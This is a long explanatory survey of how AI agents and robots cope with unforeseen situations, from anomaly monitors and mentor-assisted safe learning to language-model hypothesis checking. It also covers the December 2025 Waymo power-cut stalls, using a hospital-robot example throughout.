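They then changed the environment without warning. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure fell to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. When they made a robot arm's elbow turn three times as far as it should, the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. They also hit a real 600-gram drone with a broomstick, which caused a clear peak in the error that lasted until the drone regained its balance.

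For the hospital robot, such a monitor would compare how far the wheels should have carried it with how far it actually went. It could detect a slip without any variable for water, which makes it more useful against unknown unknowns than a detector that has to recognise wetness in an image. But it could detect the slip only after the robot had started slipping.

Setting the threshold is again difficult. The error had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball as intended, so any fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would also have raised a false alarm. Some other changes did not stand out from the noise in the average error, although they were often visible in individual variables. Domberg and Schildbach stress that an error shows a mismatch, but not its cause or whether it is dangerous. A car, for example, can correct a small error in its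 forward position more easily than a sideways one.

A simpler monitor counts failures. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that stops learning after training but keeps a set of rules about what its actions do. If one rule fails n times in a row, the agent starts learning again. If a rule fails by chance in one try out of ten, the probability that three particular tries in a row all fail is one in a thousand. Raising n reduces false alarms, but it also means more failures before the agent reacts.

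An agent could also look for unfamiliar states before it acts. In an interview, Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), Dietterich describes a plan for an agent that searches through the likely results of its actions and treats any unfamiliar state as a warning. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) reports that novelty detection reduced the harm an imperfect world model did to planning in simulated robot tasks. Looking ahead works only if the model can predict the unfamiliar state. For example, a model that omits wet floors will predict a dry corridor, so the agent will get no warning.

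### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent carries out a task as a series of steps, such as searching, editing a file or sending a message. Standard anomaly detectors handle such series poorly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first converted each step into numbers, averaged them across the series and looked for unusual averages. This method's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, stayed below 0.70. Averaging hid faulty steps, since one bad step in twenty makes up only 5 per cent of the average. Checking whether the steps matched the task raised the score to about 0.82, but this method still ignored the order of the steps and did not transfer well between formats. The paper then developed a detector that takes the order into account.

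*TrajAD* (2026) also tries to find the step where a run went wrong. It altered correct runs to produce faulty ones, and found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell the two apart, while its own detector did better. General-purpose models have improved since then, so the comparison may already be out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers created the faults themselves, so the results are weak evidence about kinds of fault they did not think of.

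### What should happen after an alarm

*TrajAD* halts the agent before its next step and returns it to the point of the error. This works if the agent has edited a document, but not if it has sent an email. For machines, Dietterich suggests in Kumar's interview that removing energy from the system is generally a good idea, so a self-driving car might slow down and pull over. But braking hard on unfamiliar snow could cause a skid or a collision from behind. The agent can also ask a person for help, if someone is available in time.

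The right response depends on what caused the alarm, and AI systems have been much better at detecting anomalies than at explaining them. In 2021, Dietterich graded AI systems by the standards of organisations with very good safety records, which treat every anomaly as a symptom of a fault in the system. AI got a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a solution. Some near misses raise no alarm. In Dietterich's example, a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians records no violation because a pedestrian jumped out of its way.

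False alarms are a problem partly because real surprises are rare. Suppose one corridor crossing in 1,000 involves an unlisted hazard, and the robot's detector catches 95 per cent of hazards but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe crossings. In 1,000 crossings it will raise about 50 false alarms and usually one correct alarm. If the robot stops each time, medicines arrive late and the staff soon learn to ignore it. Many of the false alarms will come from harmless changes, such as new lighting, that the robot could have handled.

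Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A robot might slow down after one odd reading, and stop and call a porter only after several. Designers can also delay the system's reaction, but this is dangerous when the alarm is real, as in Tempe, where Uber's self-driving car delayed braking for one second.

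## How can an agent learn of actions, objects and causes missing from its model?

An alarm shows that something is wrong with the hospital robot's model, but not what is missing from it. The robot could find out by experimenting, or someone could tell it. Some recent robots also take suggestions from language models, whose training text covers most of the things a robot is likely to encounter. Researchers have built agents that start with a badly incomplete model, fill in the gaps and then perform well, but every method so far relies on information that an agent in an open world may not have.

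### Searching for missing actions

The theory is most advanced for missing actions. Halpern and colleagues add an "explore" action to an ordinary MDP. The agent starts with a list of the actions it knows in each state and can use only those. Exploring in a state may add an action to that state's list. There are many potential actions, but most are useless. For a humanoid robot with more than 20 moving joints, they include every possible sequence of small movements, and only a few of these would carry it over uneven rocks.

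The difficulty of finding a new action depends on the discovery probability, D(j, t), which is the chance that try number t in a state will succeed, given that j actions are still missing there and the previous t − 1 tries have found nothing. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, because an action is easier to find when more are missing. As t rises, D can rise, fall or stay the same. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, who has less surface left to check after each failure. Halpern and colleagues expect D to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, who becomes less hopeful with each failure. D stays the same if every try is a random test from a fixed set of possibilities.

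In their main example there is only one state, and the agent knows that exactly one action is missing. It even knows the action's reward, which is higher than any it can currently get. D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)², so the first try succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9 and the third with 1/16. The chance that the first t tries all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

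The product simplifies because each factor splits into two fractions, such as 1 − 1/9 = 2/3 × 4/3, and nearly all of them cancel. The chance that the agent still hasn't found the action is 75 per cent after one try, 55 per cent after nine and 50.5 per cent after 99. It stays above one half however long the agent looks, so the agent's expected reward can't exceed the midpoint between what it gets now and what the missing action would earn.

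Halpern and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the infinite sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + .... The sum uses j = 1 because the last missing action is the hardest to find.

- If the sum grows without limit, the agent can learn to act almost as well as the best policy in the real environment, with a probability as close to 1 as its designer likes.
- If the sum converges and no single try is certain to succeed, there is a fixed gap in reward that no algorithm can close in every environment consistent with what the agent knows. This result assumes that there are at least two states and that a missing action could earn more than the known ones. With only one state, the sum has to use the actual number of missing actions instead of 1.

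### When to stop looking

An agent that doesn't know how many actions are missing also has to decide when to give up. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, extends R-MAX, which treats anything the agent has not tried often enough as having the highest possible reward. URMAX applies the same optimism to exploring. The agent gives up on a state after K₀ tries without a discovery, where K₀ is the smallest number for which

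D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

After K₀ failed tries in a state, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent never explores there again. The rule works because, if an action is still missing, the chance that all K₀ tries fail is at most e^(−sum), which is no more than δ/4N, where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

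With 100 states and a δ of 5 per cent, the sum has to reach about 9. The table shows how long that takes for three discovery probabilities.

| D(1, t) | Chance that 99 tries all fail | Chance that 9,999 tries all fail | Tries before URMAX gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 on every try | 37% | Practically zero | 899 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1% | 0.01% | About 12,200 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.5% | 50.005% | No number is enough, because the sum stays below 0.65 |

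The sum can also grow without limit but too slowly to be useful. If it equals ln(ln T + 1) after T tries, the number of tries URMAX needs has almost 3,500 digits. Halpern and colleagues proved that the learning time is polynomial if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, and that no other algorithm can do much better than URMAX.

URMAX doesn't need the number of states or actions in advance. It starts with low guesses, restarts with higher ones if it finds more states or actions than that, and keeps raising them indefinitely. Between increases, it follows its latest policy for long enough that the time spent testing new guesses hardly affects its average reward.

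The agent does have to know D, which Halpern and colleagues describe as its subjective probability of finding something, and D can be misspecified like other parts of the agent's model. Suppose a robot believes that every try has a 1 per cent chance of success, when the true chance on try t is 1/(t + 1)². It gives up after 899 tries, believing that the probability of having missed an existing action is less than one in 8,000. The true probability is just over one half.

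A designer can sometimes justify a value for D. For example, a helicopter's controls have a limited number of settings once the designer has divided each control's range into steps, so an agent that tests settings at random has a constant D. If D is too low for the agent to learn in a reasonable time, Halpern and colleagues recommend that engineers design the actions themselves.

In their model, exploring also leaves the state unchanged, though it may reduce the agent's reward, as when a chess player uses up time thinking. This assumption is reasonable when exploring means thinking, but a robot that discovers new movements by making them could knock over a patient's drip stand. After the robot finds a new action, it still has to try that action many times to learn its effects.

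URMAX handles new states more easily than new actions, because the agent can add a state to its model when it first reaches it. But as with R-MAX, the agent has to recognise which state it is in, so a robot that can't tell wet corridors from dry ones first needs a new variable.

### Learning from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer who has learned over several harvests which barley seed and fertiliser to use. One year, much of the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide protects against it. The farmer had never heard of the fungus or the treatment, and would probably not have discovered them by planting more barley.

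In their simulations, a software agent takes the farmer's place and stores its knowledge as a decision network, which consists of a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, a table of probabilities for each effect, and a reward that depends on some of the variables. After talking to the neighbour, the agent has to add fungus and fungicide to the diagram, work out which arrows connect them to the other variables, and revise the reward.

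Many enlarged networks would fit the evidence, because the agent could always add another irrelevant variable. Innes and colleagues narrow the choice with two principles. The agent adds a variable, an arrow or a difference in reward only if it is needed to fit the evidence, and it keeps as much as it can of what it had already inferred. The network must also allow everything the evidence shows to be possible, however rare. In tests on randomly generated problems, an agent that ignored this requirement did worse.

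The agent can reinterpret part of its past. It assumes that it never performs an action by accident, so once it learns about fungicide, it can infer that it used none in earlier years. But it can't tell which of those crops had the fungus.

That version handled one decision at a time. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extended the approach to MDPs whose states consist of many variables. Their expert knows the whole problem but not what the agent believes about it. Learning proceeds as follows:

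1. The agent acts on its current model, but picks a random action a tenth of the time.
2. The expert watches and interrupts only under certain conditions. At least ten steps must have passed since the last advice, a better action must have been available, and the agent must either be losing more reward than the expert tolerates or have gone 50 steps without finishing the task. The expert then says that a particular action would have been better in the last step.
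3. If the agent has never heard of that action, it adds it to its list.
4. The agent assumes that the advice applies whenever the situation looks the same. If the expert later gives the opposite advice in a situation that looks identical, the agent infers that it lacks a variable. It asks what differed between the two occasions, and the expert names one variable.
5. If two situations that look identical give different rewards, and none of the variables it knows can account for this, the agent asks for another variable that affects the reward.
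6. The agent revises its model and continues.

In steps 4 and 5, a contradiction is enough for the agent to discover a gap, so it needs no anomaly score or threshold. A porter might tell the hospital robot on Monday that the corridor was the better route, and on Tuesday that the ramp was. If both evenings look the same to the robot, it would learn about the wet floor by asking what differed.

### Keeping what the agent has already learned

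When the agent learns of a new variable, it has to decide what that variable might affect. Innes and Lascarides give each old explanation 90 per cent of its previous probability, and the other 10 per cent goes to copies of the old explanations that also include the new variable. Suppose the robot was 80 per cent sure that only the time of day affects how long the corridor takes, and 20 per cent sure that its battery level matters too. Its beliefs change like this when it learns of wet floors:

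| What affects the time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Time of day and battery | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Time of day and wet floor | Not considered | 0.08 |
| Time of day, battery and wet floor | Not considered | 0.02 |

The old explanations keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism. The agent discards its old counts of what happened, because they contain no values for the new variable. Keeping them to judge only the old explanations would tend to favour the new ones, which would be judged on less data. The agent uses its old estimates as a starting point, which counts for no more than five new observations in the experiments.

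This weak starting point partly answers the objection that a discovery can change the relative probability of old explanations. If the cleaner always mops in the evening, the robot may have attributed delays caused by water to the time of day. That error remains immediately after the discovery, but new observations can soon correct it.

Innes and Lascarides proved that the agent's average loss eventually falls to the level the expert tolerates, however little it knew at the start. The theorem requires every variable in the problem to affect the best policy in at least some situations.

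In the smaller test problem, Coffee-Robot, a robot has to buy coffee for its owner and gets wet if it is raining and it has no umbrella. Six yes-or-no variables and four actions give 2⁶ × 4 = 256 combinations of state and action. The robot starts out aware of only one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. In runs of 1,000 steps, it soon discovered the important variables and actions and converged on the best policy. A version that restarted its learning after every discovery took longer to converge. When the expert was more tolerant, the robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry added little to its reward.

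In the larger problem, Factory, the agent has to shape, paint and connect two parts to make products of the quality customers want. The problem has 14 variables, which give about 55,000 states, and 14 actions, for 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent starts out knowing only how to bolt, glue and drill, and believes that connecting the parts is its only goal. It converged on the best policy here too, within 10,000 steps. Innes and Lascarides compare Factory with an earlier application of MDPs with unawareness to robot motion, which had about 1,000 states.

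The expert in these experiments understands the entire problem and never makes a mistake. A real expert can't name a hazard that nobody has thought of. A real expert's mistakes could also do lasting harm, because the agent never removes a variable from its list.

### Repairing a plan after it fails

An agent without an expert can learn from its own failures. Symbolic planners are well suited to this because they describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true beforehand. The agent therefore knows what should happen at every step of a plan.

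*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) summarises three systems that detect a mismatch with the model, look for a change that would account for it, and adapt. HYDRA looks for changes that make its model match what it observes, and its designers tested it on several games, including a version of Angry Birds. Coltrane represents its model as a probabilistic program and searches for the smallest change that explains the novelty. Its tests included Monopoly with altered rules. Goel and colleagues built the third system, which combines planning with reinforcement learning, for a world similar to Minecraft.

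An agent may gain little from working out exactly what has changed. All three systems came out of SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme, and Holder and colleagues report that being able to classify a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. A robot, for example, may be able to get past an obstacle without knowing what type of change put it there.

A later system by Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, shows in detail how such a repair can work. It controls a simulated robot arm that has to put a can in a bin. A planner chooses a sequence of operators, such as picking up the can and placing it, and describes the world in symbols such as "the door is open". Each operator has its own policy for moving the arm, learned by trial and error. When something in the environment changes and an operator stops working, the agent goes through these steps:

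1. **Detection.** The agent converts its sensor readings into symbols and compares them with the effects it expected. If they don't match, the operator has failed.
2. **Diagnosis.** The agent notes which operator failed and in what state, then builds a provisional planning model that excludes the failed case. If a closed door prevents it from reaching a table, it stops assuming that it can reach the table, but still assumes that it can reach a chair. It does not yet know that the door is the problem.
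3. **Exploration.** The agent repeatedly starts from the point of failure and tries out movements. A neural network predicts the result of each movement, and the agent earns a reward equal to the square of the prediction error. This "curiosity" reward draws it towards situations it does not understand.
4. **New operators.** Whenever the symbols change, the agent writes an operator to describe the change. The effects are the symbols that changed, and the preconditions are the ones that held every time. It also generalises, so after picking up an apple it assumes that it can pick up an orange.
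5. **Imaginary plans.** The planner uses these untested operators to look for a route to the goal. Each step of the route becomes a checkpoint that earns the agent a reward, such as turning on the light, then picking up the can, then placing it.
6. **Revision.** If the agent's average reward improves, the planner lowers the cost of the operators in its route by about 5 per cent. Otherwise it raises their cost by 5 per cent, which eventually leads it to try a different route.
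7. **Storage.** Once the agent succeeds often enough, it saves its new policy as an operator for future plans.

Lorang and colleagues tested the system on five changes. In one, a locked door blocked the way to the bin, and the arm had to trigger a sensor before it could push the door open. In another, the light was off, which made one of the arm's sensors useless until the arm found the switch. Before each change, the agents succeeded almost every time. Afterwards, they trained until they reached an 80 per cent success rate or had taken 500,000 steps.

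Ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded after any of the five changes. Lorang and colleagues' system matched or beat the final success rates of earlier methods that also combine planning and learning, and it adapted fastest to four of the changes. A method called HyGOAL adapted faster to the locked door. Lorang and colleagues' planner could not include unlocking the door in a route until the arm had triggered the sensor by chance. Overall, their system converged about 20 per cent faster than HyGOAL.

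Curiosity and imaginary plans worked better together than either did alone. Curiosity could lead the agent to explore things unrelated to the task, especially after the light came back on and its sensor readings became interesting again. Planning did poorly when the symbols changed too rarely for the agent to learn useful operators.

The system still needs tens of thousands of steps to adapt, or dozens of full-length attempts. A simulator can return the arm to the point of failure each time, but a robot that has fallen over in a corridor needs someone to pick it up. The agent also builds its new operators only from symbols its designers supplied. It can learn that the door matters because it already has a symbol for it. Without a symbol for water, the hospital robot could learn only that moving forward sometimes fails.

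### Guessing what is missing, then checking

People have written about light switches many times, so an agent can learn from text that a wall switch may control a light, which is faster than finding out by trial and error. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge in a system called HUME. The robot starts with a map of the rooms and large furniture, and with general skills such as opening, picking up and placing things. It then uses a language model to suggest what else it needs to know to complete its task.

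The language model generates three kinds of hypothesis. An object may exist somewhere, such as a plate in the fridge. An object may have some attribute, such as being orange. Or an action may have an effect the robot does not know about, such as pressing a button to turn on the kitchen light. The language model also generates the conditions for checking each hypothesis. For example, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open to check for the plate, and must be holding the plate to check its colour.

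A standard planner then searches for a way to reach the goal, with checking a hypothesis as one of the available actions. To keep the search simple, it assumes that every check will confirm the hypothesis. It also multiplies the penalty for using an object by ten if the robot has not yet checked the hypotheses about it, so the plan with the lowest total penalty usually does the checking first. If a check fails, the robot records the hypothesis as false, asks for new ones and plans again.

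In one test in a home, a real robot had to deliver a zero-sugar drink. It guessed that there was one in the fridge, fetched a can, turned it in front of its camera and found that it was the ordinary version. It then guessed the kitchen island and found the right can there. In another test, it tried a light switch, went to the living room to see whether the light had gone off, and came back to try the second switch. A different robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds, saw that it added only 5, and corrected its plan.

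Xiao and colleagues compared two kinds of planner, a standard symbolic one and a language model that wrote the plans itself. They gave each planner no hypotheses, hypotheses that it treated as facts, or hypotheses that it treated as uncertain. The tests included:

- a simulated world with up to eight blocks and eight machines, half of them unlabelled, whose effects the robot had to discover;
- eight household tasks in five simulated houses, which had an average of 52 objects and 34 locations;
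- five tasks on the real robot, with three attempts at each.

In the simulations, both planners consistently failed without hypotheses. Treating hypotheses as facts helped substantially, and treating them as uncertain raised success rates further and made the routes more efficient. The real robot also did significantly better when it treated hypotheses as uncertain. A planner that treated them as facts might put the first remote control it found into the cabinet, even though the task called for one with a red button.

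These results measure planning rather than complete performance, because the researchers repeated failed grasps until they worked and put objects back when the robot dropped them. All the tests used GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025. Current models would probably write better plans on their own, so the comparison between the two kinds of planner may be out of date. The advantage of checking guesses should last longer, since even with a better model, the robot would have to look in a particular fridge to find out which drink is there.

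HUME's main limitation in handling unknown unknowns is that the task instruction has to mention the missing concepts. Given the instruction "Serve a heated chicken burger", the robot can find out about burgers, chicken and heating. But an instruction to take medicine to a ward does not mention water, so the robot would have no reason to ask about wet floors, even though the language model could provide that information. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions could also learn from failures during a task. If the hospital robot's wheels started spinning, for instance, it could query the language model for possible causes and then check them.

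Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the system may be too optimistic when a decision is risky. It treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, so it can't distinguish a likely guess from an unlikely one. Pressing the wrong light switch at home does little harm, but trying unfamiliar switches in a hospital could be dangerous.

### How a larger model can be worse

Dietterich thinks that AI systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing", and agrees with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that more knowledge is better on average and in the long run. But he warns that every addition to a model may introduce an error, which the agent's reasoning can then spread to other conclusions. The larger model may therefore be less accurate and less useful than the original.

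HUME's robot sometimes picked up a fish burger and wrongly confirmed that it was chicken, because the images were poor or its gripper hid the label. Every later step relied on that mistake, so the robot heated and served the wrong burger. Lorang and colleagues' system has some protection against such errors, since its planner gradually abandons operators that do not lead to better results. The system does not test its generalisations directly, but Lorang and colleagues recommend that future versions do.

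A new variable can make an agent perform worse even if it describes a real hazard. Suppose the hospital robot learns about wet floors and adopts the rule that a shiny floor is wet. One crossing in 100 is over a wet floor, and 90 per cent of wet floors look shiny, but so do 20 per cent of dry ones because of the polish. In 1,000 crossings, the rule causes 207 detours, of which only 9 avoid a wet floor. If each detour adds 4 minutes, the robot spends 92 minutes on detours for every wet floor it avoids. The rule is worthwhile if a slip would break the robot, but not if a slip would only delay it by ten minutes.

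Larger models also take longer to learn. URMAX uses the same cubic formula as R-MAX, so an extra yes-or-no variable, which doubles the number of states, raises the minimum number of tries 8-fold for each combination of state and action, and 16-fold in total. Innes and Lascarides' agent avoids much of this increase by connecting a new variable only to the things it seems to affect. Lorang and colleagues made their agent plan less often as training went on, because it keeps adding operators, which slows its planning.

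Dietterich's remedy is to test the model continually. This works well for the databases behind web search, where people make millions of queries a day and errors soon show up. The hospital robot's rule about shiny floors would be much harder to test. If the robot crosses the corridor 20 times a night and the floor is wet on one crossing in 100, it will take about 250 nights to cross a wet floor 50 times.

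## How can an agent learn when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A needless detour delays the hospital robot by four minutes, which it can make up on a later trip. But falling down the stairs is an irreversible error, one it can't make up for later. An agent that learns by trying every action will eventually make such an error.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

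Suppose Heaven gives 1 point a step and Hell gives 0, and two worlds differ only in which action leads where. Both worlds look the same until the agent acts, so it picks the first action with the same probability, p, in each. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and one of these probabilities must be at least a half. So in at least one of the worlds, any algorithm loses on average at least half the points it could have earned after the first step. Running for longer doesn't help, because the agent finds out where its action leads only after making a choice it can't undo. If the agent could refuse to choose, doing so would keep it out of Hell, but it would never reach Heaven.

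Any guarantee of high reward therefore needs a further assumption. The most common is that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because someone resets it after each episode. A less obvious version is to judge the agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell would then count as successful, because all its actions there are equally bad.

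Designers can instead give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy they know is safe. This works for the stairs, but not for a hazard that nobody has listed. The remaining option is outside help. An agent that can ask a mentor who knows the way to Heaven can solve the problem with one question.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

A mentor's time is limited, so the agent has to work out when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem for an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through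 all T rounds is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of chances minus the agent's own. The agent never observes these chances, because in real life it would see only whether a catastrophe had happened.

Multiplying an agent's chances of avoiding disaster in each round gives a much stricter test than averaging them. Theories of learning usually require only that the average regret per round shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. An agent could meet that requirement with a 1 per cent risk in each of 10,000 rounds and a 0.1 per cent risk in each of a million, but it would almost certainly fail in both runs. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. They also require the number of questions the agent asks to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that it gradually becomes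 self-sufficient.

They proved that no algorithm can do both in general. In their proof, they spread situations evenly along a line and divide the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help to identify the safe action in any other.

Suppose there are 25,000 sections and a million rounds, and the wrong action has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or 1 in 100,000 on average over a section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the answer for at most 4 per cent of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving all million rounds is less than 1 per cent, while a mentor who knows every section is certain to survive. As the number of rounds grows, the same construction pushes the survival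 chance of any agent that doesn't keep asking towards zero.

### When a few questions are enough

Real mentors are usually more predictable than that. A porter might use the corridor unless the floor is shinier than a certain level, so the robot would only have to learn that level. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

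The VC dimension of a class of rules is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of situations to which rules in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The porter's kind of rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would avoid the duller of two floors and cross the shinier one. The theorem applies if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated around a few troublesome points. It also applies to situations chosen by an adversary if the class meets a stricter condition.

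The agent has to know the class, and the class has to contain the mentor's policy. This is again a realizability assumption, but about the mentor instead of the world. The robot could learn to avoid shiny floors without any model of what water does to its wheels.

The agent also has to know when an old answer applies to a new situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe as the right action in a similar state. If s is the present state and s′ is an earlier one, then

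| μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

L is a fixed number. If L is 0.1 and two floors are 0.02 apart on the robot's scale, reusing the old answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Without an assumption like this, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension.

In the 2025 paper's version of the algorithm, the agent chooses a distance ε and repeats these steps:

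1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, and picks an action at random with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It checks the unfamiliar states in which it has previously asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the nearest is more than ε away, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the action it picked.
4. On a small random share of steps it also asks the mentor in order to check its candidates, and cuts the weight of every policy that disagreed with the answer.

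The random checks limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance rule limits how bad each mistake can be. Even when the agent makes a mistake, it takes an action that the mentor chose in a state no more than ε away, so the mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk.

### From survival to reward

A robot can avoid falling down the stairs by never leaving its charging dock, but then it delivers nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could avoid such mistakes and still earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. The 2025 paper proved that it can, using three reductions that each turn a method for one problem into a method for a harder one.

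The first approach starts with a learner that is shown the mentor's choice at every step. The new agent asks the mentor on about k of its T steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. If the original learner would make at most R mistakes in k steps, the new agent makes at most about R × T/k mistakes in T steps.

The second adds a rule that the agent asks when it is in an unfamiliar state. This makes the agent safe by the 2024 paper's definition, with a total added risk of at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.

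The third paper keeps the same algorithm and shows that it also earns high reward. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into two parts, one from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and one from ending up in worse states than the mentor would. The second is harder to limit. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so its behaviour does not depend on how catastrophe is defined, and the safety guarantee holds for all suitable definitions at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a definition that captures drifting away from the states the mentor would reach. The total reward lost is then at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk.

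The main theorem combines the three reductions. If a state is described by n numbers, then both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. Regret here is the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor, with both starting from the same state. The theorem allows infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets, and the agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment. Two earlier guarantees of this kind, from 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

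### What the guarantee costs

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks eventually falls towards zero, though extremely slowly when there are many dimensions. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps before the bound falls to 1 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 100 million |
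| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | A trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The first row shows how the bound is calculated. Over a million steps, the agent asks about 32,000 random questions and uses an ε of 0.001. It makes about 32 mistakes, and each can add at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 3 per cent. Multiplied by a million steps, that is a loss of up to 32,000 points. With ten dimensions, the total added risk could reach 53 per cent, so the guarantee is very weak for a run of this length.

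Most of this difficulty seems to come from the number of dimensions rather than from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 result for infinitely many states has the same exponent, even though it assumes the agent can recover from every error. In either case, the agent has to gather information throughout a large space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected in advance could significantly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, and they do not consider it ready for practical use.

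### What counts as unfamiliar?

The agent in the theorem can measure perfectly how far its present state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a good description of the state would have to place the two spots far apart.

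Local generalization is the most demanding assumption when there are unknown unknowns. If the robot's state has no information about water, a wet corridor is at distance zero from a dry one. The porter's earlier "go ahead" then appears to apply perfectly, so the robot doesn't ask. The assumption is false for every value of L, because the two situations have the same description but different risks.

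A camera would help, but perhaps not much. Suppose the sheen of a wet floor changes the robot's description of the corridor by only 0.01, while the risk of a fall rises by 20 percentage points. L must then be at least 20, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L.

### Too many questions at once

The theorems also assume a mentor who answers every question immediately. Waymo's driverless taxis did not always get immediate answers on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

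The cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

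Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

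The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo says some of the stops may have had other causes, such as congestion. Local reports of over 1,500 stalled taxis seem to give the number of stops as the number of cars.

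Standing still was not always safe. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

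A system that works on ordinary days can still fail like this. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots and one porter, who can answer one question a minute. If each robot asks once an hour, the porter is free two-thirds of the time. In a power cut, each robot might need to ask again ten minutes after its last answer. Ten moving robots are then enough to keep the porter busy all the time, so at any moment the other ten are waiting, each for about ten minutes.

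A dark signal was a known unknown, and each car had a reasonable response to it, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars to send queries about dark signals at the same time. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

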